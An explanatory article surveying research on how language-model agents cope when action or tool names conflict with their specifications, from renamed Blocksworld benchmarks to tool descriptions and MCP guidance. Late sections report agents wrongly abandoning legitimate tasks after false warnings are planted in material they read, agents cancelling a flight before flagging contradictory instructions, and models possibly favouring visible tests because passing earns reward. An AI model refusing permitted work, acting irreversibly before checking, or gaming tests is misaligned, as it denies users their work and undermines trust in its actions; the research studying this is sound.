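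The name `attack` in Mystery Blocksworld is misleading because it suggests something other than lifting a block. But it doesn't suggest any of the other three actions either, so an agent that took it literally would have no reason to choose a particular wrong action. A low score is therefore good evidence that an agent needed the usual names, but weak evidence that the new names led it to choose a different action.

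### Early results

*Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier test in which GPT-4 solved 40% of Blocksworld problems and 4% of Mystery problems. In the paper's own test, an October 2024 version of Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 49.8% of Blocksworld problems and 22.3% of Mystery problems. Gemini had 16 worked examples and the formal rules, while GPT-4 had plain-language descriptions, so the gap between the models may not reflect a difference in ability.

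Bohnet and colleagues then had Gemini criticise its own plans. For each action, the model looked up its conditions in the rules, checked whether they held, and wrote down the resulting situation. If it found a fault, it tried again, up to ten times. With five votes on each criticism, the scores rose to 89.3% and 37.8%.

When an external checker judged the plans instead, the scores were 91.5% and 37.3%. Perfect feedback on the Mystery plans helped no more than the model's own, so the remaining difficulty was mostly in finding a better plan rather than noticing that a plan was wrong.

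Some but not all of the models that reason at length before answering did better. Kharlapenko and colleagues tested several models on 300 four-block puzzles. The table gives the percentage each model solved.

| Model | Trained for long reasoning | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 40 | 2 |
| GPT-4.1 | No | 92 | 18 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Yes | 81 | 8 |
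| QwQ-32B | Yes | 96 | 35 |

QwQ-32B solved about a third as many Mystery puzzles as ordinary ones, even though it wrote more than four times as much reasoning per puzzle (about 16,200 tokens, compared with 3,600).

### Newer models on harder problems

The gap has since narrowed a great deal. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 new tasks in eight domains, including Blocksworld, Sokoban (a puzzle about pushing boxes) and package delivery. Some of the Blocksworld tasks have hundreds of blocks. Each model tried each task once with ordinary names and once with every action, fact and object name replaced by a random string. The table shows the number of tasks solved.

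| Solver | Ordinary names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planner | 234 | 234 |

When the names were random, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 6% fewer tasks, compared with 26% fewer for GPT-5 and 41% fewer for DeepSeek-R1. Gemini also reasoned for much longer, sometimes up to its limit of 65,536 tokens. Meaningful names evidently still reduced the reasoning it needed, even on tasks it could solve without them.

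Gemini's good result doesn't seem to be due to recognising the original problems despite the changed names. In its written reasoning, it consistently identified the original problem from the structure of the rules in four domains (Blocksworld, Sokoban, Transport and Floortile) but never in the other four. Yet it lost seven tasks in each group, falling from 104 solved tasks to 97 in the domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in the others.

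Random strings are uninformative names, so these figures show that strong models can plan from the rules alone, but not what they would do when a name contradicts a rule.

### Separating hard problems from unfamiliar words

A model can fail a renamed problem because it needs a long plan or because the model can't make sense of the vocabulary. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, separated the two. They defined a problem's structural difficulty as the length of its shortest plan,

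*n*\*(π) = min { |**a**| : the action sequence **a** reaches the goal of problem π },

and found it by breadth-first search, which tries every one-step plan, then every two-step plan, and so on. Renaming changes no rule, so it leaves *n*\* exactly as it was.

They took 40 Blocksworld problems and replaced a growing share of the action and fact names with meaningless tokens. Qwen 2.5-72B's results were:

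| Share of names replaced | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| 0% | 67.5% |
| 25% | 62.5% |
| 50% | 47.5% |
| 75% | 37.5% |
| 100% | 40.0% |

The model solved 27 problems with all the original names and 16 with none of them. The problems were otherwise the same, so structural difficulty can't explain the drop. The model attempted a plan every time, and the extra failures came from actions that were badly formed or impossible at that point. In some cases, the model may have used an old action name out of habit, which made the whole plan invalid, as in Qi and colleagues' renaming test. But the prompt still described the task as a "Blocks planning domain" after the renaming, which may have made the drop smaller.

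A fair comparison has to use the same problems with both kinds of names. In another experiment in the same paper, Debnath and colleagues generated 40 ordinary Blocksworld problems and, separately, 40 with uninformative names. Qwen2.5-72B solved 30% of the first set and 35% of the second, a difference of two problems. Because the problems differed, these similar scores don't show that the names made no difference. The smaller Qwen2.5-14B solved 40% of the first set and none of the second.

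Structural difficulty was easy to estimate. An old planning formula, calculated as if no action ever undoes anything, ranked problems by plan length with an average correlation of 0.93. Its estimate doesn't change with the names, so a developer who used it to decide which problems to give a model would miss failures caused by the names.

### Twenty vocabularies for one problem

Kharlapenko and colleagues went further than removing meaning. They ran QwQ-32B on Blocksworld under 20 naming schemes, and its accuracy ranged from 5% to 65%. These are seven of them:

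| Kind of name | Pick up | Put down | Stack | Unstack | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random strings | `tltezi` | `jchntg` | `deesdu` | `xavirm` | 65% |
| Unconnected verbs | `whisper` | `banish` | `entangle` | `unmask` | 48% |
| Invented words | `flixate` | `grample` | `chonder` | `sprill` | 29% |
| Cooking | `chop` | `serve` | `season` | `taste` | 27% |
| Opposites | `release` | `grasp` | `separate` | `combine` | 7% |
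| Gardening | `plant` | `harvest` | `nurture` | `prune` | 5% |
| Opening and closing | `open` | `close` | `connect` | `disconnect` | 5% |

The 65% is misleading because QwQ recognised Blocksworld despite the random strings, translated them back into the usual actions and finished in about 2,000 tokens. Kharlapenko and colleagues suspect that QwQ's training data included a version of this kind. They did not see the model recognise Blocksworld under the other schemes in their main experiments.

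The invented words are a better baseline for names without meaning. QwQ solved 96% of the puzzles with the usual names, 29% with invented words, and an average of 25% across the 14 schemes of real words in the main experiments. Real words with unrelated meanings therefore lowered accuracy about as much as invented words did, so most of the drop comes from losing the usual names.

The scheme of opposites comes closest here to swapping names. The action that picks up a block is called `release`, and the action that stacks one block on another is called `separate`. The facts have opposite names too, so a block on the table is "floating" and one with nothing on it is "occupied". Accuracy was 7% with these names and 29% with invented words, which suggests that contradictory names lower accuracy more than meaningless ones do. This is only one scheme, though, and its words may be awkward in other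 ways.

Kharlapenko and colleagues explain the low scores differently. They argue that names from a single coherent activity are hard to detach from their usual meanings because each word supports the others. The gardening scheme fits this explanation, as does a scheme of legal terms, with a score of 14%, but the cooking scheme doesn't. It is less clear whether the last scheme in the table fits, because `connect` and `disconnect` are reasonable words for stacking and unstacking. Its fact names may have lowered its score, since it calls a block lying on the table "paired".

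### How the model's idea of an action changes as it reasons

QwQ must somehow learn during a puzzle that `attack` means picking up. Kharlapenko and colleagues looked for this change in the model's activations, the lists of numbers that represent each piece of text at each layer. They processed them in three steps:

1. At regular points in the reasoning, they averaged the activations for recent mentions of each action.
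2. They subtracted the average for all the actions in that naming scheme, which leaves what sets one action apart from the rest.
3. They averaged the results for the same action across schemes, so that the effect of any one word should largely cancel out.

Writing *r* for the average in the first step, *A* for the set of actions and *N* for the set of schemes, the representation of action *a* in scheme *n* is

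*r̃*(*a*, *n*) = *r*(*a*, *n*) − (1/|*A*|) Σ *r*(*a*′, *n*), summed over the actions *a*′ in *A*,

and the representation shared by all schemes is the average of *r̃*(*a*, *n*) over *N*.

If QwQ works out what the actions do, its representation of `attack` in one naming scheme should come to resemble its representation of `illuminate` in another, because both actions pick up a block. The similarity did grow as QwQ reasoned, and it levelled off after about 7,000 tokens. Around that point, QwQ usually stopped examining single actions and began chaining them together. Representations of different actions moved apart.

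The same thing happened in ordinary Blocksworld, so it isn't only a way of coping with odd words. It also happened, slightly more slowly, in the model QwQ was built from, when the researchers had that model read QwQ's reasoning. That model could evidently revise a word's meaning before it was trained to reason at length. The later training added the habit of writing enough text to do so. An agent that calls a tool without reasoning first doesn't get that chance.

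A change that accompanies success need not cause it, so the researchers intervened. They took representations from late in correct solutions and mixed them into the model's activations early in its reasoning on other puzzles. For an activation *h* and a late representation *v*, the new activation was

*h*′ = ⅔*h* + ⅓*v*,

rescaled to the length of *h*. If the late representations contain a better understanding of the actions, the model should solve more puzzles.

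Accuracy improved only slightly, by an average of 1.4 to 1.8 percentage points over 14 naming schemes in the layers where the effect was statistically significant. Accuracy on the original `attack` scheme rose by up to 11 points, but that figure comes from the best of four layers. The researchers tested several layers and kinds of vector, and the p-values for the successful ones were between 0.02 and 0.05, so luck may account for part of the result. Representations averaged across schemes worked at least as well as those from the same scheme, which suggests that their content isn't tied to a particular word.

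Removing the representations gave a somewhat clearer result. Subtracting the right action's representation lowered accuracy by 2.9 points more than subtracting a mismatched one. In a smaller exploratory test, however, adding mismatched representations in later layers helped about as much as adding the right ones, which the theory doesn't predict. Random noise in the early layers also raised accuracy, which Kharlapenko and colleagues take as a sign that the noise weakened the words' ordinary meanings. The revised representations probably help, but the effects measured in these experiments account for only a small part of the difference between 25% and 96%.

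### Flipped labels and the effect of size

In 2023, before most of this work, Jerry Wei and colleagues tested the same kind of conflict in a simple classification task that required no planning. They gave models examples with flipped labels, so that favourable film reviews were labelled "negative" and unfavourable ones "positive". Small models mostly kept to the words' usual meanings, while large models could follow the flipped examples. This suggests that familiar meanings should become less of an obstacle as models grow.

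Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Code over Words*, using the game *Baba Is You*. The game's rules are written on the board in word blocks that the player can push around. Walls block the way only while the blocks WALL, IS and STOP are in a row. If the blocks form ROCK IS YOU, the player controls the rock.

The researchers wrote 45 situations in which the current rules called for one move and the usual meanings of the words suggested another. They measured

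Δ*P* = *P*(the move the rules require) − *P*(the move the usual meanings suggest),

where *P* is the probability the model gave each move as its immediate answer. For Llama 3, Δ*P* fell from −0.10 with 1 billion parameters to −0.18 with 70 billion. Two other families, Pythia and Qwen, also fell with size, although Qwen's values stayed positive. When the prompt gave the rules in the form of code, Δ*P* rose with size in all three families, and Llama 3 70B reached 0.29.

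These figures are for immediate answers without reasoning. When two Qwen2.5 models reasoned step by step through complete games with conflicting rules, the 7-billion-parameter model won 6.7% of the games and the 72-billion-parameter model won 20.0%. Larger models may have stronger initial tendencies and still be better at overriding them.

### LAVA IS SAFE

For complete games, Xu and colleagues made three tiers of levels. In the first, the rules match ordinary expectations, as in WALL IS STOP. In the second, the rules conflict with those expectations, as in LAVA IS SAFE or WALL IS YOU. In the third, the player has to change the rules mid-level, for example by making walls passable to escape and then solid again to stop a pursuer. The table shows the percentage of levels won.

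| Player | Expected rules | Conflicting rules | Changing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, after a tutorial video | 95.6 | 82.2 | 78.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, listing its moves | 62.2 | 13.3 | 10.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, listing its moves | 57.8 | 13.3 | 8.0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, writing a program to play | 71.1 | 31.1 | 28.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, writing a program to play | 68.9 | 31.1 | 30.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, writing a program to play | 62.2 | 53.3 | 42.0 |
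| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned, with a search program | 93.3 | 75.6 | 62.0 |

Conflicting rules lowered people's scores by 13 points, and lowered Gemini's and Claude's by more than 40 when the models listed their moves. The drop for people means either that the conflicting levels are somewhat harder as puzzles or that people also find such rules confusing. The gap between people and models is still large enough to matter.

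Familiar meanings may not have caused all of the models' losses. The published prompt lists the active rules but doesn't define words such as STOP and PUSH, so a model needs prior knowledge of the game. A model that lost a level with LAVA IS SAFE might have treated the lava as dangerous, or it might have lacked prior knowledge of exactly what SAFE does.

The last row of the table is for the researchers' own remedy. They fine-tuned the model to write a short Python program that computes the next position from the current one, according to the rules on the board. A conventional search program then uses that program to find a winning sequence of moves. If the rules change, the model writes a new program.

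The training data came in about 600 pairs. Both halves of a pair showed the same map, but their rules contradicted each other, such as WALL IS STOP in one and WALL IS PASS in the other. For a map *v*, two sets of rules *r*⁺ and *r*⁻, and the correct programs *c*⁺ and *c*⁻, training minimised the average of

−log *P*(*c*⁺ | *v*, *r*⁺) − 2 log *P*(*c*⁻ | *v*, *r*⁻).

A model that used only the map would write the same program for both halves and get at least one wrong, so it has to read the rules to do well on both.

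Much of the remedy's lead comes from the search program. Even with expected rules, where nothing was misleading, its win rate was 31 points higher than that of Gemini, which listed moves. Ordinary fine-tuning used the same search, so comparing the remedy with it shows more clearly the effect of training on pairs of contradictory rules. The pairs raised the score from 88.9% to 93.3% with expected rules and from 60.0% to 75.6% with conflicting ones, where reading the rules mattered more. The method also won 72.4% of levels with combinations of words it hadn't trained on, such as WALL IS MELT. However, it needs a setting where researchers can easily produce such pairs.

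### Neutral and loaded words for winning

Alam (2026) isolated the effect of a single pair of words in *Beyond Perception Errors*. In the VLM-Fix benchmark, a model sees the final position of a simple game, such as noughts and crosses or Reversi, and has to identify the winner or loser. In Reversi, the player with more pieces wins under the standard rule, and the player with fewer wins under the inverse rule. The pictures are the same for both rules, so a difference between the two scores can't come from how hard the pictures are to read.

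The question has three wordings. The plain wording asks for the winner or loser. The neutral wording replaces these words with made-up tags: the player with fewer pieces "is KAP", and the question is who is KAP. The loaded wording uses the same tags but adds that KAP means a favourable outcome and POM an unfavourable one. The table shows average accuracy for 14 models that accept images as well as text. Guessing would score 50%.

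| Wording | Standard rule, direct answer | Inverse rule, direct answer | Standard rule, with reasoning | Inverse rule, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner and loser | 67.1 | 52.5 | 85.0 | 74.1 |
| Neutral tags | 65.4 | 63.1 | 84.8 | 84.1 |
| Loaded tags | 66.2 | 53.5 | 85.5 | 77.3 |

The inverse rule lowered scores by 15 points with the ordinary words and by 2 with neutral tags. Most of the loss returned when the tags were given their meanings, so the unfamiliarity of the tags did not explain the difference. The models had trouble accepting that, under the rule, a player with fewer pieces could be in the better position or a player with three in a row in the worse one. Reasoning raised all the scores but left a gap of 11 points with the ordinary words.

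Some models scored well below the average of about 50%, too low to be explained by guessing. On Reversi, Molmo2-4B scored 65% under the standard rule and 22% under the inverse one, so it must have favoured the ordinary answer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the one exception to the general pattern, scoring 66.8% under standard rules and 71.7% under inverse ones.

Alam also checked that the models could use the information in the question. When the prompt asked directly which player had more or fewer pieces, or who had formed the winning line, they scored 71.0% and 68.8% in the two conditions. Most models therefore answered the inverse question about as well as the standard one when it didn't mention winning. They also had trouble with the inverse rule when they received the board as text, so the images didn't cause the difficulty.

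When two small Qwen models were trained on only the standard rule or only the inverse rule, they improved on that rule but fell below their original scores on the other. Training on both rules in two of the games improved the scores in the other two. Xu and colleagues' contradictory pairs similarly make the familiar answer wrong half the time.

The loaded tags suggest that neutral naming has limits for tools. A developer could rename `archive_record` to `function_01`, but a description calling it an archiving tool that erases records would reintroduce the misleading idea of archiving.

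### Six versions of every problem

A test can separate the possible explanations by using six versions of each problem, with accurate, uninformative or misleading names and either a complete specification or none. The versions without a specification are controls that show how well an agent does using the names alone. None of the studies above used all six versions.

The table shows some possible results for an imaginary game in which the agent chooses from four actions, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The figures are invented, and each is the percentage of correct first actions.

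| Complete: accurate | Complete: uninformative | Complete: misleading | Missing: accurate | Missing: uninformative | Missing: misleading | What it would mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 90 | 90 | 95 | 25 | 5 | The agent follows the specification, even though the names pull strongly the other way |
| 95 | 90 | 15 | 95 | 25 | 5 | The agent can use the specification but goes by a familiar name when there is one |
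| 95 | 30 | 10 | 95 | 25 | 5 | The agent ignores the specification or can't understand it |
| 95 | 60 | 60 | 95 | 25 | 25 | The agent misses the accurate names, but the "misleading" ones don't point to any particular action |
| 95 | 90 | 85 | 95 | 85 | 80 | The agent recognises the game without its specification, so the test can't show whether it reads one |

In the fourth row, misleading names do no more harm than uninformative ones, with or without a specification. This may be because neither `attack` nor `feast` suggests another action on the list. Names like `release` and `grasp` are a better choice because an experimenter can predict the mistake they should cause.

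The third row has two explanations, and only a separate check can distinguish them. Solving a problem with a conventional planner confirms that the rules are sufficient, but not that a language model understands them. Alam's direct questions about the board are a good example of a check of understanding. They go further than PIPE's review, in which people judged whether new names changed a task's difficulty. For an action game, the experimenter could ask the agent what is true after `feast` A from B, preferably in a separate session because the question would draw the agent's attention to the rules.

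### First actions and later recovery

The problem that starts with A on top of B shows why the first action deserves its own score. The only possible first move is to unstack A. In the scheme of opposites, unstacking is named `combine` and stacking is named `separate`. An agent that goes by the names will write `separate` to take the blocks apart, which fails because its hand is empty.

If the game reports the error and lets the agent continue, the agent may try `combine` next and go on to solve the problem. A score for the whole run would count that as a success, even though the first action shows that the agent followed the name. The second action shows that the agent can learn from an error, but an agent with real tools may not get a second chance if its first call deletes something.

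Scores for whole plans can distort results in the other direction. If an agent gets each action right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it completes a ten-step plan without a mistake about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰). At 90% per action, it does so about 35% of the time (0.90¹⁰). A large drop in solved problems may therefore come from a modest rise in errors at each step. Most of the planning studies here report only whole-plan scores, so their losses can't be compared directly with the error rates for single tool calls.

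### Names that reveal a test

A model may also infer from odd names that it is in an experiment. QwQ recognised a known benchmark behind the random strings, and Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised four of the disguised domains. In Xu and colleagues' game, Gemini 3 Pro planned briefly under ordinary rules but reread its instructions when it met ROCK IS YOU. A model that sees `feast` in a list of block movements has good reason to read the rules with unusual care. It has less reason to with `archive_record`, which looks like any other tool, so tests with strange names may overstate how carefully an agent reads in ordinary work.

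More plausible names reduce the risk that a model will suspect a trick. An experimenter can use names that a careless developer might have chosen and put one misleading name among many accurate ones, much as Anand and Chattaraj placed their canary tools among ordinary tools. Where a model's reasoning is visible, the experimenter can also separately score the runs that mention a trick, a puzzle or a known benchmark. If first actions are much more accurate in those runs, suspicion may explain part of that accuracy.

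## What an agent should do when name and specification disagree

Suppose a user asks an agent to archive last year's invoices. The agent has a tool named `archive_records`, but according to its description, the tool permanently deletes the records it is given. An agent that reads both the name and the description will notice the conflict and have to decide what to do.

### What following the specification requires

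A specification describes what a tool does, but it doesn't tell the agent to use the tool. An agent that follows the specification of `archive_records` believes that the tool deletes records, so it won't use the tool to archive the invoices. If the user had wanted the invoices erased, the same belief would be a reason to use it.

The agent shouldn't be certain of that belief, though. A contradiction shows that someone made a mistake, which can be in either the name or the description. The developer may have changed the function from archiving to deleting and kept the old name so other programs wouldn't break. Or they may have copied the description from a neighbouring `delete_records` tool and forgotten to edit it.

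In *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for conflicts between documentation, code and the software environment in 575 agent skills. They found at least one conflict in 67.4% of the 488 skills from GitHub. To repair a conflict between documentation and code, they first worked out what the skill was meant to do. They then changed the code to match, or narrowed the documentation if the code couldn't do what the documentation described.

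Three models also attempted 49 tasks with the unrepaired skills. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the error and failed in 30% of its runs, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash did so in 12%. When the documentation and code contradicted each other, the models recovered in 13 of 18 cases. They failed more often when the documentation described a feature that the code lacked. The recovery rate is mildly encouraging for `archive_records`, but it comes from only 18 cases, and these agents, unlike most that call tools, could read the code.

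### Four policies

An agent could follow the specification, trust the name, ask for clarification, or test the tool safely first. The table shows what the agent would do with `archive_records` under each policy.

| Policy | User wants the invoices archived | User wants the invoices erased |
|---|---|---|
| Obey the specification | Doesn't call the tool | Calls the tool |
| Trust the name | Calls the tool | Doesn't call the tool |
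| Ask | Explains the conflict and waits | Explains the conflict and waits |
| Test first | Tries the tool on a disposable record, then decides | Tries the tool on a disposable record, then decides |

The best argument for obeying the specification is that a description has room for limits and warnings that don't fit in a name. "Permanently deletes" is also a specific claim that few people would write by accident about a tool that archives. The main objection is that descriptions go out of date. Shi and colleagues' figures suggest that about 13% of MCP tool definitions don't match the code.

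Trusting the name makes most sense when the description is obviously out of place, as with the exchange-rate function that had a weather description. If the tool only reads data, a wrong guess does little harm. Trusting the name is hardest to justify with `archive_records`, because ignoring the warning would do serious harm if the warning is true.

The agent can ask the user, who may know the answer or can at least decide whether to take the risk. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) distinguishes three gaps that justify stopping. If the agent lacks a required input, it should ask for it. If it can't confirm something it needs to know, it should pause. If the next step has serious consequences that the user hasn't approved, it should explain them and request approval. The last two apply here, since the agent can't confirm what the tool does and the user approved archiving, not deletion. However,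 questions interrupt people, and the user may know no more about the tool than the agent does.

An agent that tests the tool can settle the disagreement without relying on either the name or the specification. But it needs somewhere safe to run the test, which many agents don't have.

### When asking is worth the interruption

A small calculation with invented figures shows how much the stakes matter. Let *p* be the probability that the description is right, *L* the loss if the agent deletes the invoices, and *c* the cost of asking. Acting on the name has an expected loss of *pL*. If the user's answer settles the question, asking costs only *c*, so it is better than acting on the name when

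*pL* > *c*, which is the same as *p* > *c*/*L*.

With *L* = 1000 and *c* = 5, the threshold is 0.5%, so the agent should ask unless it is more than 99.5% sure that the description is wrong. Knowing that names are generally more accurate than descriptions can't make it that sure. In the earlier example with invented error rates, the name was accurate in 84% of conflicts, so *p* is 16% and the expected loss from acting is 160.

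The agent can also decline to use the tool. If the tool really does archive, declining leaves the invoices unarchived, at a cost of, say, 20. These are the expected costs of the three choices:

| Probability that the tool deletes | Act on the name | Ask | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 5 | 20 |
| 16% | 160 | 5 | 17 |
| 50% | 500 | 5 | 10 |
| 90% | 900 | 5 | 2 |

Asking has the lowest expected loss when *p* is between 0.5% and 75%. Above 75%, the agent should not use the tool and should tell the user why.

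*L* is smaller when the action can be undone. If deleted invoices stay in a recycle bin for 30 days and restoring them counts as a loss of 20, the threshold for asking rises from 0.5% to 25%. An agent that puts *p* at 16% could then act on the name, with an expected loss of 3.2. If restoring them were a loss of only 4, the agent should never ask, because asking is itself a loss of 5. But a recycle bin helps only if someone notices the mistake in time, and the agent needs to learn about the bin from a more reliable source than a description it already doubts.

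If users approve requests without reading them, the calculation underestimates the expected loss from asking. Suppose users wrongly approve one in five calls that would delete data. At *p* = 50%, the expected loss from asking is then 5 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 1000 = 105, far more than from declining. A vague request such as "Run `archive_records`?" makes this mistake more likely because it repeats the misleading name. The agent should instead tell the user that the tool may permanently delete the invoices.

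### What MCP says about trusting descriptions

Under Model Context Protocol's *Specification* (2025), developers should treat "descriptions of tool behavior such as annotations" as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. Annotations are optional labels that mark a tool as, for example, read-only or destructive. The protocol's July 2026 page on tools makes the rule for annotations mandatory for client software and recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call.

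The rule is about how far to trust the server. It gives an agent no reason to prefer the name over the specification, because the same server supplies both, and it doesn't settle which one to believe when an honest developer has made a mistake.

Model Context Protocol (2026), a post on tool annotations, explains that a server can label a tool read-only and still delete files. It advises developers to enforce guarantees with controls such as sandboxing. By default, client software should assume that a tool without annotations may be destructive. Software that followed the defaults and asked before destructive actions would ask before running `archive_records`, even if the model had missed the conflict between the tool's name and specification. But the post acknowledges that clients vary in how strictly they apply the defaults, and that developers of autonomous agents often see confirmations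 as friction.

An untrusted description can still be useful as a warning. If a tool from an unknown server is described as deleting data, the agent can take that seriously, since doing so requires only a question or a test. But the agent shouldn't become less careful because a description says the tool is harmless.

### Which specification models follow

Models may already favour some kinds of specification over others. In *When Specifications Conflict*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave models two rules that produced different answers to the same question. They wrote each rule as a formula, a sentence containing mathematical notation, a plain-language statement, or a set of worked examples. Neither rule was the correct one, so the answer showed only which rule the model had followed.

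They ran every comparison four times to cancel out two other possible influences, the order of the rules and the content of each rule. One pair of rules was 9*x* − 23 and 9*x* − 27. For *x* = −15, the first gives −158 and the second −162. With a formula set against examples, the four trials look like this:

| Shown first | Shown second | Answer if the model follows the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 9*x* − 23 as a formula | 9*x* − 27 as examples | −158 |
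| 9*x* − 23 as examples | 9*x* − 27 as a formula | −162 |
| 9*x* − 27 as a formula | 9*x* − 23 as examples | −162 |
| 9*x* − 27 as examples | 9*x* − 23 as a formula | −158 |

A model that always used the rule shown first, or one that preferred 9*x* − 23, would follow the formula in two of the four trials. A rate well above 50% therefore indicates a preference for formulas.

Wang and colleagues tested models on 550 pairs of conflicting rules. Counting only answers that matched one of the two rules, models followed a formula over plain language 87% of the time, a formula over examples 93% of the time, and plain language over examples 78% of the time. They followed sentences with notation about as often as formulas.

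Within each of three model families, the preference for rules over examples tended to be weaker in more capable versions. When examples conflicted with plain language, Llama-3.3-70B followed the examples in 3% of cases and GPT-5.4-nano in 56%.

The differences were larger in programming tasks where the documentation specified one behaviour and the visible tests another. Gemma-3-4B followed the tests in 16.5% of cases, Kimi K3 in 94.0% and Claude Opus 4.8 in 97.1%. Capability doesn't fully explain these differences, because GPT-5-nano followed the tests more often (85.7%) than the newer GPT-5.6-Terra (69.3%). A strong model may give more weight to concrete evidence of what a program should do, or it may have learned in training that passing the tests earns the reward. Only the first explanation would be a reason to expect the model to rely on a trial of `archive_records` over the tool's description.

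When given conflicting rules about medicines, all nine models favored the stricter rule, choosing it in 52% to 87% of cases. They did so whether the stricter rule came from the real drug label or the researchers had made it up. If models do the same with tools, they will tend to believe a description that warns of deletion because it is cautious, whether or not it is accurate.

In these trials the models had to give an answer. When Wang and colleagues changed the mathematical prompt to allow the answer "uncertain", DeepSeek-V4-Pro chose it in 6% of trials and GPT-5-nano in 17%. "Uncertain" was always a reasonable answer, because the rules conflicted every time and nothing in the prompt favoured either. GPT-5-nano gave it in 64% of trials when a formula conflicted with a sentence containing notation, but in less than 2% when any kind of rule conflicted with examples. It may have chosen "uncertain"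 less often when one source looked more authoritative. Or it may have missed the conflict, since detecting it requires first working out the rule behind the examples.

### Whether agents stop and ask

When two servers offered tools with the same name, Claude Sonnet 5 usually asked the user which to use, while three other models never asked. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the ability to stop more broadly, with 263 pairs of tasks. The two tasks in each pair differ by a single change, and the agent should complete one but refuse or ask for clarification in the other. An agent that always acts or always refuses gets no pair right.

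The best of the 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got both tasks right in 59.5% of pairs. On average, models correctly handled 81% of the tasks they should complete and 59% of those they should not. They had the most trouble with contradictions. The average model got 33% of pairs right when instructions conflicted and 28% when the agent found conflicting evidence during the task, compared with 67% when a tool was missing. None of the conflicts was between a tool's name and its description, but the results give little reason to expect that agents would reliably stop for `archive_records`.

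Models also weren't more careful when more was at stake. They stopped correctly in 58.5% of the tasks that would have changed something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and in 61.8% of those that only required a report. Seven models cancelled a flight before pointing out that the instructions for rebooking it were contradictory, when it was too late for a question to prevent the harm. A harness can avoid this by requiring approval before a destructive call, so that the timing doesn't depend on the model.

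### Learning what a tool does by trying it

Hallinan, Venkatesh and colleagues (2026), in *OpaqueToolsBench*, studied how well agents can learn about tools from their results. In one part of the benchmark, they replaced function names with meaningless ones and removed some or all of the documentation. The functions did simple jobs such as fetching the weather or calculating an area. Their method, ToolObserver, works in a loop:

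1. The agent attempts the task with whatever documentation it has.
2. A second model reads the calls, results and error messages, and writes better documentation.
3. The agent tries again, until the second model has nothing to change or the loop reaches its limit.

The second model doesn't see the right answer to the task. With only meaningless names, GPT-5 completed 80% of the tasks after an average of 3.4 rounds. With real descriptions but no information about parameters, it initially scored 0 because it kept calling the tools without arguments. Its score then rose to 86%, compared with 95% with full documentation. This improvement is weaker evidence of learning what tools do, because the descriptions already explained that.

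Trying the tools helped less when a single result revealed little about a tool. In the chess tasks, every tool suggested a move, but each specialised in a different stage of the game. GPT-5 picked the best tool 24% of the time at first, 40% after learning from earlier games, and 64% with full documentation. When the tools differed only in playing strength, learning from earlier games raised the figure from 25% to 29%, while full documentation raised it to 100%. With a set of search tools, accuracy rose from 21.8% to 22.1%, compared with 27.8% with full documentation.

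None of these tools had a name that contradicted its description, so the experiment doesn't show whether agents would think to test one that did. Failed calls also did no harm. With `archive_records`, a safe test would take more preparation:

1. Create a dummy record in a copy of the system.
2. Call the tool on that record alone.
3. Look for the record in the live list and in the archive.
4. Try to restore it.

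The third and fourth steps matter because the tool might return "1 record processed" whether it archives or deletes the record. *Contract2Tool* (Babu and Iyer, 2026) similarly compares a system's state before and after a call to find effects that the documentation leaves out.

An agent can test its tools without using many more tokens. Mao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight Tool Probing*, let a model try out a set of tools once, before any task, and save what they returned. During later tasks, the agent saw up to three relevant excerpts at each step. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's success rate rose from 41.75% to 49.75%, while total token use, including the preparation, rose by 9%. But the method needs an isolated sandbox that developers can reset, and a tool on someone else's server may not have one.

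A test is also only as reliable as the result the tool returns. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) found that persistently misleading search results were much worse for an agent than none. The agent's F1 score, which measures how well answers match the correct ones, was 44.8 with accurate results, 22.3 with no results and 4.7 with shuffled ones. A dishonest server could similarly mislead an agent by archiving a dummy record in the sandbox and deleting real ones later.

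### Refusing because of an alarming word

An agent can also be too quick to treat a tool's name as a warning. It might refuse to call a tool named `kill_process`, even though the tool's description explains that it closes a program that has stopped responding. Reading the description would correct this mistake. XSTest, a test of needless refusals in chat models, attributes such refusals to lexical overfitting, which means reacting to certain words rather than to what the request means.

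Xiao (2026), in *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, found a related problem in agents that use tools. He added false warnings, such as an urgent compliance hold, to material that agents read during 51 legitimate tasks. Gemini 3 Flash wrongly gave up on 9.8% of the tasks with its ordinary prompt and 86.3% with a prompt to put caution first. The same change raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate from 21.6% to 64.7% and GPT-5.4's from 27.5% to 41.2%.

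In a separate test of seven tasks where stopping was correct, models tended to stop more often when given an explicit warning than when given a plain statement of the same facts. The difference was statistically significant for only one of the three models and didn't appear consistently in a second setting.

General advice to be careful is therefore a poor remedy for misleading tool definitions. Xiao got better results by labelling how trustworthy each source was and telling agents to check a warning against official records or the underlying content before giving up. On 15 document tasks with false warnings, this raised Gemini's completion rate from 13% under the cautious prompt to 100%, and GPT-5.4's from 33% to 73%. Similarly, an agent that reads "permanently deletes" in the specification for `archive_records` should check what the tool does before deciding whether to use it.

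## Whether training or redesign can make agents follow the specification

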